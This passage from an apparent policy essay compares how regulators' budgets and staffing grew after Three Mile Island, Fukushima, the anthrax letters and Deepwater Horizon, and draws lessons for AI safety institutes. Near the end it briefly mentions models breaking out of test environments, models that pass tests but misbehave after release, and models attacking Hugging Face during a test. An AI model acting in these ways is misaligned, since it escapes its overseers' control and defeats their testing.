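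The same offices also employed natural resource specialists, who earned about $79,200 in both government and private companies in 2012. Most offices told GAO that pay did not hinder hiring or keeping these specialists, so pay probably caused much of the difficulty with engineers. An AI institute may likewise find it easier to recruit policy specialists than people who can test advanced models.

Slow hiring made the problem worse. The two offshore bureaus hired 23 petroleum engineers and 35 inspectors who started between October 2012 and March 2013. Hiring an engineer took 197 days on average and hiring an inspector took 182, compared with the government's target of 80. Officials said that by the time they contacted good applicants, many had found other work.

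If Congress approved the $27 million at the end of March 2027 and NIST took 197 days to fill a post at the US center, the first recruits would start in mid-October, after the fiscal year had ended.

Still, the offshore regulators did hire people. Farquhar (2014), an Interior official, told Congress of "literally scores of new hires" at the safety bureau in the Gulf of Mexico. The bureau's petroleum engineers were also fairly likely to stay. Fewer than 7 percent left in fiscal 2012, compared with 9.1 percent of federal employees overall. Interior's onshore agency, which had to recruit in oil boom towns, lost almost 22 percent of its petroleum engineers that year.

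The Interior Department tried several remedies. The ocean energy bureau offered engineers and geologists a special salary rate 25 percent above the basic federal scale, according to FEDweek. A 25 percent raise would still have left the average federal engineer's 2012 pay about $40,000 below the private average. The onshore agency made new inspectors agree to repay about $48,000 in training costs if they left within two years of certification.

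It is unclear how well any of this worked. GAO found in a later audit that Interior had not evaluated the results by 2016. Interior had also made little use of the recruitment and retention payments it could already offer. More generous pay rules are unlikely to help an AI institute much if its managers don't use them.

Many officials told GAO that vacancies had reduced the number of inspections. Offices borrowed staff from each other and paid overtime, which GAO considered unsustainable. These officials had an interest in asking for more staff, but 40 of the 44 offices surveyed responded, so the complaints were probably not confined to a few managers.

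### The four events compared

| Event and program | Increase | Time to peak | After ten years | Were posts filled? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Three Mile Island, NRC | Spending up 67% from 1979 to 1983, or about 20% after inflation | At least four years | No verified figure for 1989 | Congress provided 146 for 1980; no verified count of hires |
| Fukushima, NRC | No increase in staff | None | 28% fewer budgeted staff in 2022 than in 2012 | The NRC was cutting posts |
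| Anthrax letters, HHS biodefense | From $294 million to about $4 billion a year | Mostly within two years | $3.9 billion in 2012 | No verified federal count |
| Anthrax letters, state and local grants | Roughly $940 million in the first year | About four years | Down more than 38% from 2005 to 2012 | Yes at first, but preparedness posts later declined |
| Deepwater Horizon, offshore regulators | 60 new posts sought at first | No verified figure | No verified figure for 2020 | Many, but slowly |

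The table's years are fiscal years. Money rose much faster after the anthrax letters than after Three Mile Island, probably because the attacks were deliberate and came just after September 11. An agency can also spend money on research contracts and stockpiles faster than it can recruit inspectors. That may be why the largest increase in the table has no clear record of staffing.

### What made the increases last

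The NRC had reason to keep its inspectors long after Three Mile Island had left the news, because it has to oversee every operating plant. Congress cannot easily cut those inspectors without deciding that some plants need less oversight. A legal duty may similarly help the EU's AI Office keep its posts. But duties protect staff only while there is enough work, and the NRC shrank after an expected boom in reactor construction did not happen.

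Fees also help. A 1990 law made nuclear companies pay for almost all of the NRC's budget, and the agency's net cost to taxpayers fell to about zero the next year. The companies' share is now usually 90 percent, according to RadWaste Monitor. For fiscal 2020 the NRC expected $728.1 million in fees, about 85 percent of its enacted budget.

When fees from companies fund a regulator, a legislator can support more inspectors without taking much money from other programs. This may matter more for safety agencies than for others, because voters give little credit for preparedness. But Congress still decides how much the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) can spend each year. Fees also give companies a reason to complain about the regulator's size, and a law signed in January 2019 limited both the NRC's overhead and the yearly fees it could charge operating reactors. The NRC's staff shrank by a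 quarter between fiscal 2014 and its 2021 budget request, even though fees covered most of its budget.

Fees could suit the US center better, because the AI industry is growing. Five large developers paying $5.4 million each would cover the $27 million that the president requested, without taking anything from NIST's other laboratories. But testing is voluntary, and a company might stop submitting models if it had to pay for each test. Congress would probably need to require either testing or the fee. It would also have to keep companies from negotiating their fees with the people who test their models.

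Permanent posts are harder to cut than grants. When a grant shrinks, a health department may have to end a job that the grant paid for. State departments relied on the federal government for 77 percent of their epidemiology funding in 2017, so federal cuts could affect jobs in every state. Sharfstein and Lurie argue that emergency money was too temporary and too restricted to build a modern public health workforce. The US center's technology loan had the same weakness, and Britain's extra £120 million may too.

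The preparedness grants continue, however. HHS awarded almost $900 million through its public health and hospital programs in fiscal 2024, according to GAO's *Public Health Preparedness* (2026). In March 2026, ASPR, the HHS office responsible for preparedness, announced another $240 million for hospitals (ASPR 2026). A program can last more than 20 years after a crisis but pay for far fewer people than it did at the start.

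### The case against growing after a crisis

Extra money after a disaster is not always spent well. Sharfstein and Lurie describe health departments whose preparedness programs had a closet full of expensive new computers and radios that could not work together, while other divisions faced cuts year after year. Lurie had led the federal preparedness office, so she is partly criticizing a system she helped run.

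Governments may also prepare for a repeat of the last disaster. Health departments practiced for smallpox and large anthrax attacks. Congress designed BioShield around deliberate attacks even though SARS, a natural outbreak, had spread to several countries the year before. In October 2019 an international index ranked the United States first for readiness, but more than a million Americans then died of COVID-19. Sharfstein and Lurie blame weak data systems, too few laboratory tests and a depleted workforce, problems that a stockpile of anthrax vaccine does not address.

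AI institutes could make a similar mistake. After the summer of 2026, ministers and legislators will want more tests of whether a model can break out of its test environment. The next serious incident may instead involve biological weapons, or a model that passes every test but behaves badly after release.

Some of the post-2001 investment helped against a different danger, COVID-19. Sharfstein and Lurie trace the rapid development of vaccines partly to earlier research on SARS and influenza, and to purchasing powers that Congress had created in 2006. BioShield is harder to judge. It had added 11 products to the national stockpile when *The pharmaceuticalisation of security* called its success a matter of considerable debate. Most of the products are for attacks that have not happened, and nobody can tell whether the stockpile deterred anyone.

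Expanding research can create new dangers. *A Descriptive Analysis of the Use of Chemical, Biological, Radiological, and Nuclear Weapons* warns that each experiment with dangerous germs carries a risk of accident or sabotage, and counts well over 50 highest-security laboratories worldwide, operating or under construction. The FBI concluded that a scientist at an Army biodefense laboratory had sent the anthrax letters. He died before any trial, and a National Academy of Sciences panel found that the science alone could not prove it. AI testing also carries some risk, since OpenAI's models attacked Hugging Face during a test.

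An agency can also hire faster than its management improves. From 2013 on, leaders of the new offshore safety bureau started several management reforms but completed none successfully, according to Oil & Gas Journal's *GAO report finds BSEE leaders relied more on consultants than staff*. GAO gave employees in the bureau's regional offices more credit for its progress than it gave the leaders.

The risk of waste is a better reason to spend carefully than to keep an agency small. GAO had identified staffing problems in offshore oversight before the Deepwater Horizon deaths, so the hiring that followed partly corrected an existing problem. An institute could decide in advance which general skills it lacks, such as designing reliable tests or investigating incidents, and request those posts when money becomes available. It would then be less likely to hire only for the incident in the news.
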